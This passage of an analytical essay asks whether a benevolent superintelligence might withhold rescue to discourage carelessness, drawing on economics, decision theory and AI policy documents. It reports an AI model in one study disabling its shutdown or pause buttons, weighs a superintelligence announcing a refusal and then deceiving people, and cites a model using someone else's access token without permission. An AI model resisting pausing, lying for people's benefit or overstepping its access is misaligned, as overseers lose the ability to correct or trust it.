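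The result is nearly the same if rescue is cheap but not free. The climber wrongly skips care only when it would cost him at least (p − q)r, so the waste per climb cannot exceed (p − q)c. If a rescue flight costs 1 unit instead of 200, that limit is less than a tenth of a unit. The problem would be worse with a less advanced AI that could save nearly everybody but only at great expense.

A helper who dislikes idleness in itself can still face the dilemma when her help is free. In the earlier invented example, one Samaritan is annoyed when she helps somebody who does not work. If her help cost her nothing, her payoffs would be 11 for helping a worker, 10.5 for helping an idler, 7 for refusing a worker and 0 for refusing an idler. These are still the active Samaritan's preferences. The passive Samaritan wanted mainly to save her money, so free help would remove her dilemma. A superintelligence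 that cared only about how well people's lives went by their own standards would therefore face neither version of the problem, while one that disapproved of idleness would still face the active version.

### What it could do instead of refusing

A superintelligence would also have tools that a rescue team or a government lacks. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could advise him, let him look inside, hand him box B, burn box A, or quietly move the diamond. The friend could also let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky used the story to distinguish what people ask for from what they want, but it also applies to rescue. Only letting Fred make the mistake resembles refusing to rescue the climber, and the other options get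 him the diamond without a hard lesson.

Prevention has its own drawback if it works by stopping people from doing what they choose. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold asked whether a powerful AI that had to be reliably aligned with human values would end up policing people, and described a trade-off between safety and autonomy. Yudkowsky pointed to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. Under his own proposal, the AI would have needed less agreement among people to rule out a particular disaster than to steer them towards a particular future. A superintelligence that diverted a storm would restrict the climber less than one that locked the trailhead.

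A superintelligence could also tell careful climbers from careless ones. The rescue team could do that too, and still flew out to rescue the careless ones. But a superintelligence could use this knowledge to warn each climber of his own risk, or to charge him for what his carelessness costs other people.

Step 6 therefore does not follow from step 5. Even where carelessness is a real loss, a superintelligence would want to bind itself only if it would later be tempted to abandon its best remedy. Heitzig and Potham found that their AI would choose to bind itself, but for a different reason. In their example, one perfectly rational person thinks the AI might do anything it has not ruled out. The AI commits to a fixed policy because that lets him plan better. It commits to the policy it would have judged best anyway, even if that policy includes rescuing him.

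### Harm that rescue cannot undo

Even free rescue may come too late, as when a fall kills someone instantly. If the loss falls on the climber himself, it is already part of r, and he takes it into account when he packs, though he may misjudge it. Suppose rescued climbers lose 100 on average instead of 10, but he believes that rescue is perfect. Care would cost him 8 and save him 9.5, but he skips it. The obvious remedy for this mistake about the odds is to tell him the truth.

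A free rescue flight can still create a Samaritan's dilemma if accidents harm other people. Suppose each accident also does 200 worth of harm, which no rescuer can repair, to somebody lower on the mountain. A climber who is sure of his own rescue still packs light, and the total cost is 21 per climb. If he expected no rescue, fear for himself would make him careful, which would also make the person below safer, and the total would be 14. With both care and rescue, it would be 9.05. The dilemma arises because rescue removes the climber's own reason for care but can't undo the harm to the person below.

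Refusing to rescue him would be a crude answer. Societies restrain people who endanger others without threatening to abandon them, and a superintelligence could stop the rock from falling or forbid the route. Refusal would become a serious option only if the superintelligence were instructed to rescue people but never to intervene beforehand.

Heitzig and Potham hypothesized, without formal analysis, that their AI would act early. Having something dangerous gives a person more options now but may take away most of his options later. They thought the AI would provide such a thing only if it believed he would most probably not harm himself with it, and would be even less willing if he might harm somebody else.

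### Skills that decay

People who stop doing something because a superintelligence does it better may be unable to do it when the superintelligence fails. Studies of today's much weaker systems show how this can begin. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave Turkish high-school students an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. Compared with students who never had the chatbot, they did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse once they had to work without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

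More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) argues that current systems give too much help.

These losses come mainly from being helped, and a far-sighted helper can take them into account without committing itself in advance. Suppose human surgeons need to perform 10,000 operations a year to stay competent, and two more of their patients die each year than if a superintelligence had operated. Suppose also that the superintelligence has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, and that without trained surgeons 10,000 people would die before hospitals could train new ones. Keeping the surgeons in practice then leads to two extra deaths a year but prevents ten on average. That benefit is still in the future when the superintelligence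 decides who will operate, so it would still want to hand over the operations. It might save even more lives by having the surgeons practice on simulated patients.

People can also neglect a skill because they expect help. A student who expects a superintelligence to help him all his life may never learn medicine. By the time somebody needs a doctor, the superintelligence cannot change that choice by refusing to treat the patient. The student may consider the risk to himself if the superintelligence fails, but he has little reason to consider the risk to everyone he might have treated. This is a Samaritan's dilemma, although paying people to study medicine would probably do more good than refusing to treat the sick.

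How much either loss matters depends on how likely the helper is to fail. Heitzig and Potham suggested making an AI assume that it has a small chance of starting to act at random, or even of turning against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people capable of managing without it.

They also found that dependence could make an AI less willing to be paused. In one of their simplified cases, the AI can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because people would lose its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or can do far less without the AI than with it. Such an AI would therefore be less willing to let people pause it as their skills decayed, which could matter a great deal if it turned out to be less benevolent than its builders believed.

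Yudkowsky worried in particular about people losing the skill of moral thinking. He hoped that his proposed AI would provide emergency first aid and "a breathing space to grow up", but he did not want it to argue with people about ethics or show them its reasoning. He thought that people who asked it for answers might one day be unable to find them any other way.

### Achievements that need real stakes

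In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what people would do if AI went well and nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he called "post-instrumental". The Independent gave climbing Everest as an example of what Bostrom calls artificial purpose, since nobody needs to climb it but people find meaning in doing so. In a review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people already regard a helicopter ride to the summit as cheating. A superintelligence that could put anyone on the summit would not spoil the climb for those who still chose to climb.

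Rescue is harder to decline. Some climbers might feel that an ascent would not count unless they could die on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the helpers would be absent. Alexander asked what should happen if a climber there fell into a crevasse and shouted that he regretted his choice. He thought people would have to agree on some mechanism beforehand, perhaps a safe word. He left open whether the law should allow zones without any such mechanism.

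This case has the time inconsistency of the Samaritan's dilemma but not the carelessness, since the climber may have packed both stoves. Buchanan's recipient would rather the helper stayed free to give, whereas this climber asks the superintelligence to commit to not rescuing him because he wants the danger to be real. A superintelligence that cared about him might agree in January and then want to rescue him in July. In the worked model, giving up rescue adds 4.95 to a careful climber's expected loss, so the commitment makes sense only if he values the danger at least that much. It is hard to know whether he does, and many people seem to find a chess match exciting although no one's life is at risk.

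Yudkowsky was concerned with a broader stake, namely whether people's choices affect how their lives go. In *Free to Optimize*, an AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 on his own and gives him the other $250. One imagined speaker says that the man made nearly all the money himself. Another replies that the AI would have given him the full million if he had done nothing, so his work made no difference. The second speaker would prefer an AI that gave everybody $1,000,000 outright and left them to earn what they could on top.

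The AI that makes up the difference reduces its gift by a dollar for every dollar the man earns. This is a stronger version of the implicit tax on saving in Lagerlöf's model. A fixed gift removes that tax, just as Dijkstra's helper removed it by moving first. The fixed gift costs 4,000 times as much in this example, which a very rich helper might not mind. The man and the AI are in a Samaritan's dilemma if he stops working because he expects the AI to make up the difference. He might instead work just as hard and only regret that his work made no difference, which isn't a Samaritan's dilemma, though he has still lost something he cared about.

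Yudkowsky tentatively proposed that the AI improve the rules of the world and then leave people to live by them, "free of meddling gods". People don't pray to gravity, because they understand how it works and know that it applies without exception. His 2004 essay had similarly imagined replacing the present background rules, under which everybody ages and dies, with a small set that anyone could learn. A rule that made falls less dangerous might make climbers bolder, but, like a seat belt, it would not rely on a promise that someone could break.

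A theory of what makes life meaningful can support much greater restraint. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book, explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could not do if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom answered that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Hammerton thought Bostrom had shown this was plausible but had not defended it against rival theories. If Metz is right, dangerous mountains would not help much, because a climber who risks his life on Everest still produces nothing that anyone needs. The superintelligence would have to leave some real work undone. A doctor is needed only if somebody is ill, so preserving the doctor's source of meaning would require leaving other people ill. This reason for restraint does not depend on anybody being careless, and the patients could fairly object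 to it.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne made a related argument about God in *Is There a God?* (1996). He suggested that if God regularly cured cancer when people prayed, they would no longer face a serious choice about whether to look for a cure or to avoid smoking. This argument applies even if helping takes no effort, as with God's miracles. Swinburne thought that not even God could give people real responsibility for one another and also guarantee that they never came to harm, and this limit would apply to a superintelligence too. But he also relied on claims that would not be true of a superintelligence. He held that God, as the source of people's lives, has rights over them that a stranger lacks, and that God can compensate victims after death. He also thought that God had reason not to make his presence too obvious, because people who were certain of it would find it too easy to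 behave well. People would have built the superintelligence, would know that it was there, and could ask why it had not come. Swinburne was also explaining why God might permit the suffering that already exists, not advising a new helper to leave people to suffer.

### Ruining oneself for a larger share

Some things, such as land on Earth and, eventually, energy and matter, would stay scarce even if a superintelligence made most goods cheap. Giving one person more of these would leave less for others, so helping would still have a downside even if it took the superintelligence no effort.

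Suppose everybody starts with 100 units, and the superintelligence later evens out whatever is left. In a population of ten, someone who burns 50 units loses only 5, because the other nine bear the rest. In a population of eight billion, that person loses almost nothing, and will burn the units for a pleasure worth just 1 unit. If everybody does the same, they each end up with 50 units and a pleasure worth 1, when they could have had 100. This is the same squandering as in the earlier models, with far more recipients, and better rescue would not prevent it.

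Heitzig and Potham expected that their AI would generally split a stock of resources equally between two people, unless power rose very steeply with resources. They were not considering how people might respond. But an AI that favours whoever has least power would presumably also send more to someone who had already burned his share.

The loss is much smaller if the superintelligence guarantees a decent life instead of an equal one. If a decent life takes 1 unit, a person who burns all 100 gets 1 back and has lost 99, so few people would do it. This resembles Anderson's limited guarantee. But the limit is hard to keep to, because another unit would do far more for the person with 1 than for neighbours with 100. A superintelligence that cares equally about all of them will want to give that person more, and people who foresee this will squander again. The whole argument from step 1 to step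 6 then applies, and the superintelligence would have a reason to bind itself to the lower guarantee.

A person could also threaten to ruin himself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) illustrates commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to give way, so commitment can be used to coerce. Somebody who refused all food until he received a larger share would coerce a helper that cared whether he lived in much the same way.

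Because rescuing him takes few resources, the superintelligence can partly avoid the problem by offering him food without the larger share. His threat works only if he can refuse the food and the superintelligence respects his refusal. It could feed him by force, but that would be treating him much as Williamson's robots treat people. The superintelligence could probably recognise a bluff, so only people who would really starve themselves could extract anything. That would give others a reason to become such people, as the owner of the bomb did on Parfit's island.

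Few people with comfortable lives would go that far, but a superintelligence looking after billions would encounter some who did. If it gave in to them, more people would try it. A policy of never giving in would work better, as long as people believed it. If one man didn't believe it and refused to eat, the superintelligence would have to let him starve, force him to eat, or give in and expect others to follow his example.

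## Whether a superintelligence could credibly commit not to rescue

If a superintelligence decided never to give in to the man starving himself for a larger share, it would have to make people believe it. The same is true of any other refusal it might announce, in the few cases where refusing could do some good. Could it bind itself, and could people tell that it had? Should it still keep the promise if that meant letting a catastrophe happen?

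### Power and promises

The rescue team could bind itself by selling its helicopter because it could not easily get another one. A superintelligence could soon replace almost anything it gave up, and in general a more capable helper has more trouble making a credible promise not to help.

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) considered the extreme case, asking whether an omnipotent being can make rules that bind itself. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it makes such a rule, because there is then something it cannot do. If it can't, there is already something it cannot do. Mackie saw the same paradox in the British Parliament, which was supposed to be able to pass any law. The question is whether it could forbid all later parliaments to nationalise the banks and also forbid the repeal of that law.

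He answered by distinguishing the power to act from the power to decide what powers anyone will have later. Parliament may have unlimited power of the second kind today and use it to limit what future parliaments can do. But no institution can have unlimited power of both kinds at every moment of its existence. On this account, a being that could do anything could bind itself only by permanently giving up some of its power.

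Mackie also thought it made sense to say that a human mechanic had built a machine he could not control. A superintelligence, which would be powerful but not omnipotent, might do the same. It could build a second system as strong as itself to block rescues. But if the second system cared about a climber who called for help, it would have the same reason to allow the rescue as the first had to attempt it. If it didn't care about him, it would be as powerful as the first and indifferent to human life, and building it would be a large risk to take to get climbers to carry a second stove.

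North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied rulers with a similar difficulty. English kings in the early seventeenth century could change the terms of their loans after borrowing, because nobody could stop them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest but demanded a renewal, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. They argued that concern for reputation seldom restrains a ruler for long, because a king fighting for survival in a war cares little about future loans.

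After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Opponents of the Crown had already dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove a third was credible. These limits on the king's power allowed him to borrow more. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade.

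Scholars dispute how much 1688 explains. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that giving several bodies a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on how partisan interests divide a society. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports the critics' view that the most important reforms came earlier and that interest rates did not improve sharply after 1688, but it defends the importance of 1688 by citing a different set of reforms.

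Even if North and Weingast are right, the English solution would be hard to copy. No Parliament would be strong enough to remove a superintelligence, and it would be hard to find anyone who wanted to enforce its promise. Parliament represented lenders, who lost out whenever the king broke his word. When a superintelligence breaks a promise not to rescue a climber, the climber and his family are delighted. The losers are the people who will bear the cost of next year's careless climbers, and most of them will never connect that cost with this rescue.

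### Acting on the policy it would have wanted

A superintelligence might keep to its plan even if nobody else could make it do so. Some researchers have proposed decision theories (accounts of how a rational agent should choose) under which this would take no willpower. An agent that follows one of these theories does what it would have wanted itself to do beforehand, like McClennen's resolute chooser.

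Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagined an AI that knows its own source code and decides what the code should output for a given input. The AI considers the effects of that output wherever someone has run the same code or predicted its answer. In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the AI $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the AI nothing. Dai's AI pays anyway, because it still compares policies as though it had not seen the coin, and before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

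This approach is called updateless decision theory. According to the entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where Dai worked out the idea, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay once they see heads, although they would have agreed to beforehand. The entry treats this as a safety problem because an AI whose plans change in this way has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is inherently risky.

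A call from a careless climber is like the coin landing heads. It puts the agent in the one situation where its policy leaves it worse off, while the policy's benefits come from all the climbs that ended safely because people expected a refusal.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a related theory and illustrates it with a story from Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a lift into town if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but 99 times out of 100 she can tell whether he is lying. Once he is in town, he has nothing more to gain by paying. If he reasons this way, the driver will probably see it and leave him in the desert, a loss the paper sets at $1,000,000. If she misjudges both kinds of men equally often, a man who would pay loses about $11,000 on average, and a man who wouldn't loses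 $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think he should pay. They want an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best results, counting the reactions of anyone who has accurately predicted it. They compare the driver's prediction and the man's later choice to two calculators working out the same sum. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to imagine one answer changing while the other stays the same. An agent that thinks this way acts as it would have bound itself to act, without needing a contract or a hard manager.

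The same reasoning that leads the man in the desert to repay his rescuer can lead an agent on the mountain to leave a climber to die. Suppose that climbers predict the agent perfectly and that it must choose between always flying to the rescue and never flying. With the worked model's original numbers, it would never fly, but if careful climbers still had a 2 percent chance of an accident, it would always fly. In both cases it would do better with a policy of rescuing only climbers who took care. A climber who correctly predicted that policy would always take care, so the agent would never have to turn anybody away.

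Not everyone accepts that a choice is rational because people who make it do well. In one test case, a reliable predictor sets out two open boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that the person choosing would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. *On Functional Decision Theory* presents the opposing view that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who choose this way find the second box empty.

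The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps that theory's recommendations but explains them as something like cooperating with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. A rescue team that reasoned this way would stay home in July out of loyalty to the plan it made in January, and would have to explain why that loyalty justifies letting someone die.

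There is also no satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about what would happen if its own procedure gave a different answer. A different answer is logically impossible, like two and two making five. Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap the main drawback of their theory, though they thought the difficulty was technical and not philosophical.

### Climbers who were not predicting anything

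An agent of this kind has a reason to withhold rescue only if climbers' earlier choices actually depended on what its policy would be. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the condition with an imaginary disease, in which an arterial lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives most of them cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but quitting does not remove the lesion, so a smoker gains nothing by it. The hitchhiker does gain by being someone who pays, because the driver's decision depends on a prediction of whether he will pay, while the lesion does not depend on any prediction about the smoker.

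Many people who need rescue did not choose their precautions by predicting whether the agent would save them. One climber never heard that there was a rescue policy, another always packs light regardless of who is on call, and a third took every precaution and was hit by a rock. None of them would have prepared differently if the agent had been more willing to refuse, so the agent has no reason to refuse them.

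A superintelligence may have to refuse people who don't respond to its policy if it cannot tell them apart from those who do. Suppose some climbers in the worked model respond to the policy and the rest pack light regardless. Refusing everyone costs 13 for each climber who responds and 100 for each one who doesn't, while always flying costs 21 per climber. Refusing is therefore better only if more than about 91 percent of climbers respond. If flights cost nothing, the agent has no reason to commit to refusing.

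Ordinary people would also be poor predictors of a superintelligence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that trying to model someone's decision procedure is in many ways very similar to judging them by their reputation. Climbers would have to rely on reputation, and they could learn little from a long record of rescues about a situation that had never come up. Their choices would therefore depend only loosely on what the agent would do.

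A superintelligence might be able to work out which climbers had counted on being rescued, and refuse only them. But this would give people a reason to make themselves impossible to influence. It would rescue a climber who had trained himself to ignore every warning, but not one who had considered the odds and gambled on being rescued.

### Whether people could tell

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players can see each other's commitments. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Tennenholtz applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and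 betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

Cooperation that depends on identical text is fragile, because a stray space would prevent it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, later designed FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

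In a rescue, the climber has to be able to read the team's mind, but the team doesn't have to read his, because it can look in his pack. If a short program sent the helicopter only to climbers with two stoves, and nobody could change the program after he had read it, he would pack two stoves.

A superintelligence would not be a short program. Today's most capable AI systems consist mainly of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and a person could read every one without learning what the system would do later. If Anyone Builds It argues that even if an AI could make a binding commitment, people could not distinguish the commitment from a lie or from an honest mistake the AI had made about itself. The AI might offer them tools for checking, but they could not verify that the tools were reliable. A promise an AI made while it was weak might also mean little once it became much more capable,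 just as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

That argument concerns an AI that cares nothing for people and promises to treat them well. A benevolent superintelligence would be promising to leave people in danger. Evidence of kindness would make the first AI's promise easier to believe, but it would make this one harder to believe, because the more firmly people believed the superintelligence was benevolent, the more reason they would have to expect rescue.

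Some doubt may be enough to deter carelessness, though. In the worked model, the climber takes care if he thinks there is more than a 7.5 percent chance that nobody will come. People who cannot read a superintelligence cannot rule out that it will refuse, so it could keep climbers careful for a while by saying only that it might not come. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating chances from a record, gives a one in 14 chance of refusal after twelve calls that all brought a rescue. That is about 7.1 percent, just below the climber's threshold. With 300 careful climbers a year, twelve calls take about eight seasons.

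### Announcing a refusal and rescuing anyway

The superintelligence could also lie. Fischer (1980), *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, named this idea in the economics of taxation. As in Chari's model, the government is tempted to tax savings once people have made them. According to UC Davis' *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, a set of lecture notes on Fischer's model, a government choosing at that point taxes the savings and leaves wages untaxed. A dissembling government promises beforehand not to do this, and after people have believed it and saved, it breaks its promise for their benefit. The citizens it deceived can end up better off than if it had been honest.

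On the mountain, the superintelligence would announce that it will never rescue anybody, and then rescue everybody who needs it. Climbers who believed the announcement would take care and still be rescued if they needed it, which is the best outcome in the worked model.

If a superintelligence promised not to rescue climbers but secretly did, people would find out. It might disguise its rescues as luck, such as a gap in the storm or a well-placed ledge. But if 300 careful climbers a year really had nobody to help them, about fifteen would be expected to die over ten seasons. If none did, people would conclude that the superintelligence was rescuing them. To keep the secret, it would have to let some climbers die, which the lie was meant to avoid.

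The lie could also do harm while people believed it. A stranded climber who thinks nobody is coming may try to get down in the dark when he should have stayed in his tent. A town that believes the announcement may pay for a rescue team it doesn't need.

After people discovered the lie, they would have reason to doubt everything else the superintelligence told them. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025) studied a similar problem for governments. In their model, citizens want a public service but think there is only some chance that the government is honest and won't divert the money. If that chance is too low, they expect any tax to leave them worse off, so the best policy is to collect nothing and go without the service. Similarly, a superintelligence that nobody believed could no longer keep climbers safe by warning each of them about his own risk, which is one of the gentler measures that would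 have made refusal unnecessary.

Some developers already rule out this kind of deception for their own systems. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, Anthropic asks them not to tell even white lies.

### Building the rule in

People might design an AI in advance that will not rescue them in certain circumstances, perhaps by giving the decision to a less lenient agent, as Rogoff recommended for central banks. But the hard manager in the climbing example refused to fly in storms only because each flight cost 300. If a superintelligence could make the same flight for 1, an agent with her priorities would fly every time. It would refuse only if it counted the climber's losses at about a thousandth of their value or less. Its designers would have to make it almost indifferent to human life, which could also affect the many other decisions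 it makes.

A rule can be much narrower than an agent's priorities, so it would do less damage elsewhere, but the designers would have to get it right. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argued that following moral rules would not by itself make AI systems safe. He pointed out that people can be no more confident in such a system than they are that four things are all true: the rules are correct, the process that instils them works, the system applies them correctly, and it comes close enough when it can't apply them directly. If people were 90 percent sure of each, and the four were independent, they could be only about 66 percent sure of all four.

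Today's developers face a smaller version of the choice between rules and judgement. Anthropic says in its constitution that it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in its model, Claude. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly, but it thinks they often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It therefore keeps only a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping anybody make weapons that could cause mass casualties. The list restricts Claude's own conduct and does not require it to stop other people from making such weapons. When somebody's life is at risk, Claude should at least refer them to emergency services or give them basic safety information, and businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off.

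The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025 set out a chain of command in which businesses and users may change many default rules but cannot override others. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, the model should offer safety guidance and encourage them to contact the authorities or other professionals, but it should not take on a wider responsibility for preventing harm. However severe the danger, it should not act on its own initiative outside its conversations and assigned tasks.

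Neither company asks its models to turn people away so that others will take more care, and Anthropic's firmest instruction about danger to life is to help. But both companies do ask their models to forgo some interventions that would do good. Anthropic says it wants Claude not to escape human control even when doing so would be right, and that it accepts the resulting losses, because people cannot yet check whether an AI's judgement deserves that much trust. This argument for restraint differs from Buchanan's because it would hold even if the restraint had no effect on how people behaved.

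A company can revise its own document, and both companies have done so. As North and Weingast argued about kings, a rule is less credible when its maker can easily change it. If a developer had taught its AI not to rescue people, everyone in an emergency would know that they could ask the developer to change that rule.

Training a limit into a model also does not guarantee that the model will stay within it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission, in one case using an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else.

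### When the rule proves mistaken

A rule against rescue can also be too binding. Suppose people build a superintelligence that will never intervene to save them, and nobody, including the superintelligence, can lift the rule. To use invented numbers, say the rule makes people careful enough to save 1,000 lives a year, but each year brings a one in 10,000 chance of a plague that would kill a billion people and that only the superintelligence could stop. Its makers would be right that people take more care when they can't expect rescue, but the rule would lead to an average of 100,000 deaths a year, 100 times as many as it prevents.

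D'Alessandro argues that safety should usually come before an AI's moral principles, partly because people can typically reverse safety measures but cannot reverse human extinction. This is a reason to avoid a ban on rescue that nobody can lift. Such a ban looks like a safety measure because it limits what a powerful system may do, but it lacks the reversibility that helps justify putting safety first.

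An updateless agent would be more flexible than a fixed rule, because its policy could cover plagues. It would intervene unless it judged that refusing would have made governments more careful about plagues, by enough to justify the deaths. But that judgement would rest on what it believed before the plague began. If those beliefs were badly wrong, or had left out plagues altogether, it could keep to a mistaken policy for the same reason it keeps to a good one.

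The makers could write in an exception for catastrophes, such as having the superintelligence leave individual climbers to themselves but step in whenever a million lives were at stake. Everyone would then know that it covered the largest risks. A government would have a reason to spend less on the security of its laboratories, just as a climber who expects rescue has a reason to spend less on safety, and a laboratory accident could kill far more people than one on a mountain. People might also be safer taking a risk in large numbers than alone. Because the superintelligence would rescue a city of a million on a flood plain but not a single family, each family would have a reason to build where others are building. The exception would therefore make the worse of King's two equilibria, in which everyone moves to the flood plain, more tempting.

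Instead of fixing the exceptions in advance, people could keep the power to release the superintelligence from its rule, which would let them correct a mistake. In Mackie's terms, they would keep the power to decide what powers the superintelligence has. But the commitment would be only as firm as their resolve, and they would face the same temptation as the helper. A population in danger would vote for release as readily as King's settlers would vote for their dam. A superintelligence that cared about them might also urge them to do it, and it would probably be very persuasive.

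The procedure for lifting the rule could make it harder to lift in some cases than in others. Suppose it required several independent bodies to agree, as changing the terms of a loan did in England after 1688, and then a 30-day wait. The rule would hold for every stranded climber, since none could survive that long. There would be time to lift it during a slow pandemic but not during a nuclear war, so people would have to choose between a shorter wait, which would weaken the rule everywhere, and no rescue from the fastest disasters.

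A weak commitment may still be enough to make the climber prepare. If he knew that people would release the superintelligence from its commitment for nine calls in ten, he would still pack the second stove. For the plague, the same odds would mean 100 million expected deaths, which nobody would accept. The people able to release the superintelligence would want to be nearly certain of doing so in time, and the more certain they were, the less reason governments would have to guard their laboratories.
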